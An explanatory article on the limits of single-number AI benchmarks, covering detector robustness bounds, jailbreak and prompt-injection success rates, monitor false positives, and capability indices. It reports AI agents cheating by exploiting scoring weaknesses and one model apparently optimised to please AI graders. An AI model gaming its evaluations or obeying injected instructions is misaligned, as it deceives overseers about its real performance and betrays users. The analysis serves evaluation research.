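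Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and for 850 of them all, no change of up to three edits alters its answer. A request can get through after such a change only if the detector had already missed it, which is true of 100 requests, or if the change altered the detector's answer, which is possible for 150. So at most 250 requests, or 25%, get through. Without the miss rate β, a detector that flags nothing would look perfectly safe, because the robustness score R doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

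The proof is sound, but R is very hard to calculate. Substituting three characters in a 100-character request gives about 134 billion variants, even with only the 95 characters on a standard English keyboard. Testers can try some of these, but failed attacks show only how high R might be, while the bound requires a guaranteed minimum value of R.

Maloyan also treats jailbreaks and prompt injection, the attacks that worry developers most, as outside the bound. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and it may add whole paragraphs to a request. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. For these attacks, Maloyan offers a formula fitted to attack data, which he presents as an approximation without a guarantee. One of his attacks combined small changes with paraphrases and succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B,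 a small model that was judging other models' answers.

For models that write free text, Maloyan defines a second score based on the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The score compares these probabilities before and after a change to the prompt, at every token of the model's answer to the original prompt. It measures the difference at each token with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure related to KL divergence that lies between 0 and 1. The score for a prompt is 1 minus the average divergence across these tokens under the worst change.

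Maloyan does not prove a limit on V from this score, and an example shows why doing so is difficult. Suppose a model's refusal is 200 tokens long and starts with "Sorry", and a small change to the prompt makes the model certain to start with "Sure" instead. The first token contributes a difference of 1. But the comparison then continues along the original refusal, and the probabilities may be identical at the other 199 tokens. In that case, the average difference is 0.005 and the score is 0.995, even though the model now complies.

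Distance in meaning is harder to define than distance in pixels. Changing every pixel by one brightness step almost never changes what a picture shows, but changing one letter turns "the patient can now eat" into "the patient can not eat". A paraphrase can also replace most of the letters and keep the meaning. Edit distance is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a change to a text affects its meaning.

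An embedding can give a better measure of the distance between requests, but the distances depend on which network produced it, so two teams using the same distance limit may test against different sets of rewordings. Deciding whether a reworded request has the same harmful aim is also much the same problem the detector is supposed to solve.

### Cheating, guessing and real work

Developers and outside testers also summarise a model's behaviour as a single rate. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks on 1 December. One of them measures how often agents exploit weaknesses in the scoring instead of completing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%.

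If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of task, but this wouldn't work for the second model. Even at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

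A person or a model must also decide which runs count as cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model as the monitor in its own tests and checks it against examples that people have identified. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases, but false positives raise the measured rate. With a false positive rate of 5%, as in METR's results, a monitor would flag 5% of the runs of a model that never cheated, so it couldn't measure a cheating rate of 0.8% unless people checked its flags.

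Another benchmark, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher cheating rates. Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate, at 11%, and Muse Spark 1.3 the next lowest, at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, so the rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

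A low cheating rate doesn't imply resistance to attackers either. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Attackers got it to follow their instructions within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend on the number of attacks allowed. If the attacks were independent, a single one would succeed against Nvidia's model about 17% of the time.

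A model can also seem different in ordinary use than on a benchmark. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi warns users about reward hacking by GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. Zvi, who gives a personal judgment rather than a measured rate, thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

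A model that rarely cheats may still guess when it doesn't know an answer. A tester could measure guessing by leaving out the questions the model gets right and counting how often it answers the rest wrongly instead of declining. But this rate wouldn't show how many wrong answers a user will see. A model that knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 12 wrong answers, while one that knows 40 and guesses on 25% of the rest gives 15.

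General capability scores have the same limitation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that on software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met that standard.

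Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in an earlier round in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two of them could decide a comparison. If all 11 count equally, a model gains about 18 percentage points over another by completing two tasks that the other fails entirely.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on other tests of professional work. It came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering. OpenAI also reports that Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. But Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was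 used, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

A tie on an index can also come from the choice of tests. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within a week. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the first version and by 57 to 55 on the second, which added new tests and dropped one that had become too easy. On the third version, which added two more tests, both models scored 53.
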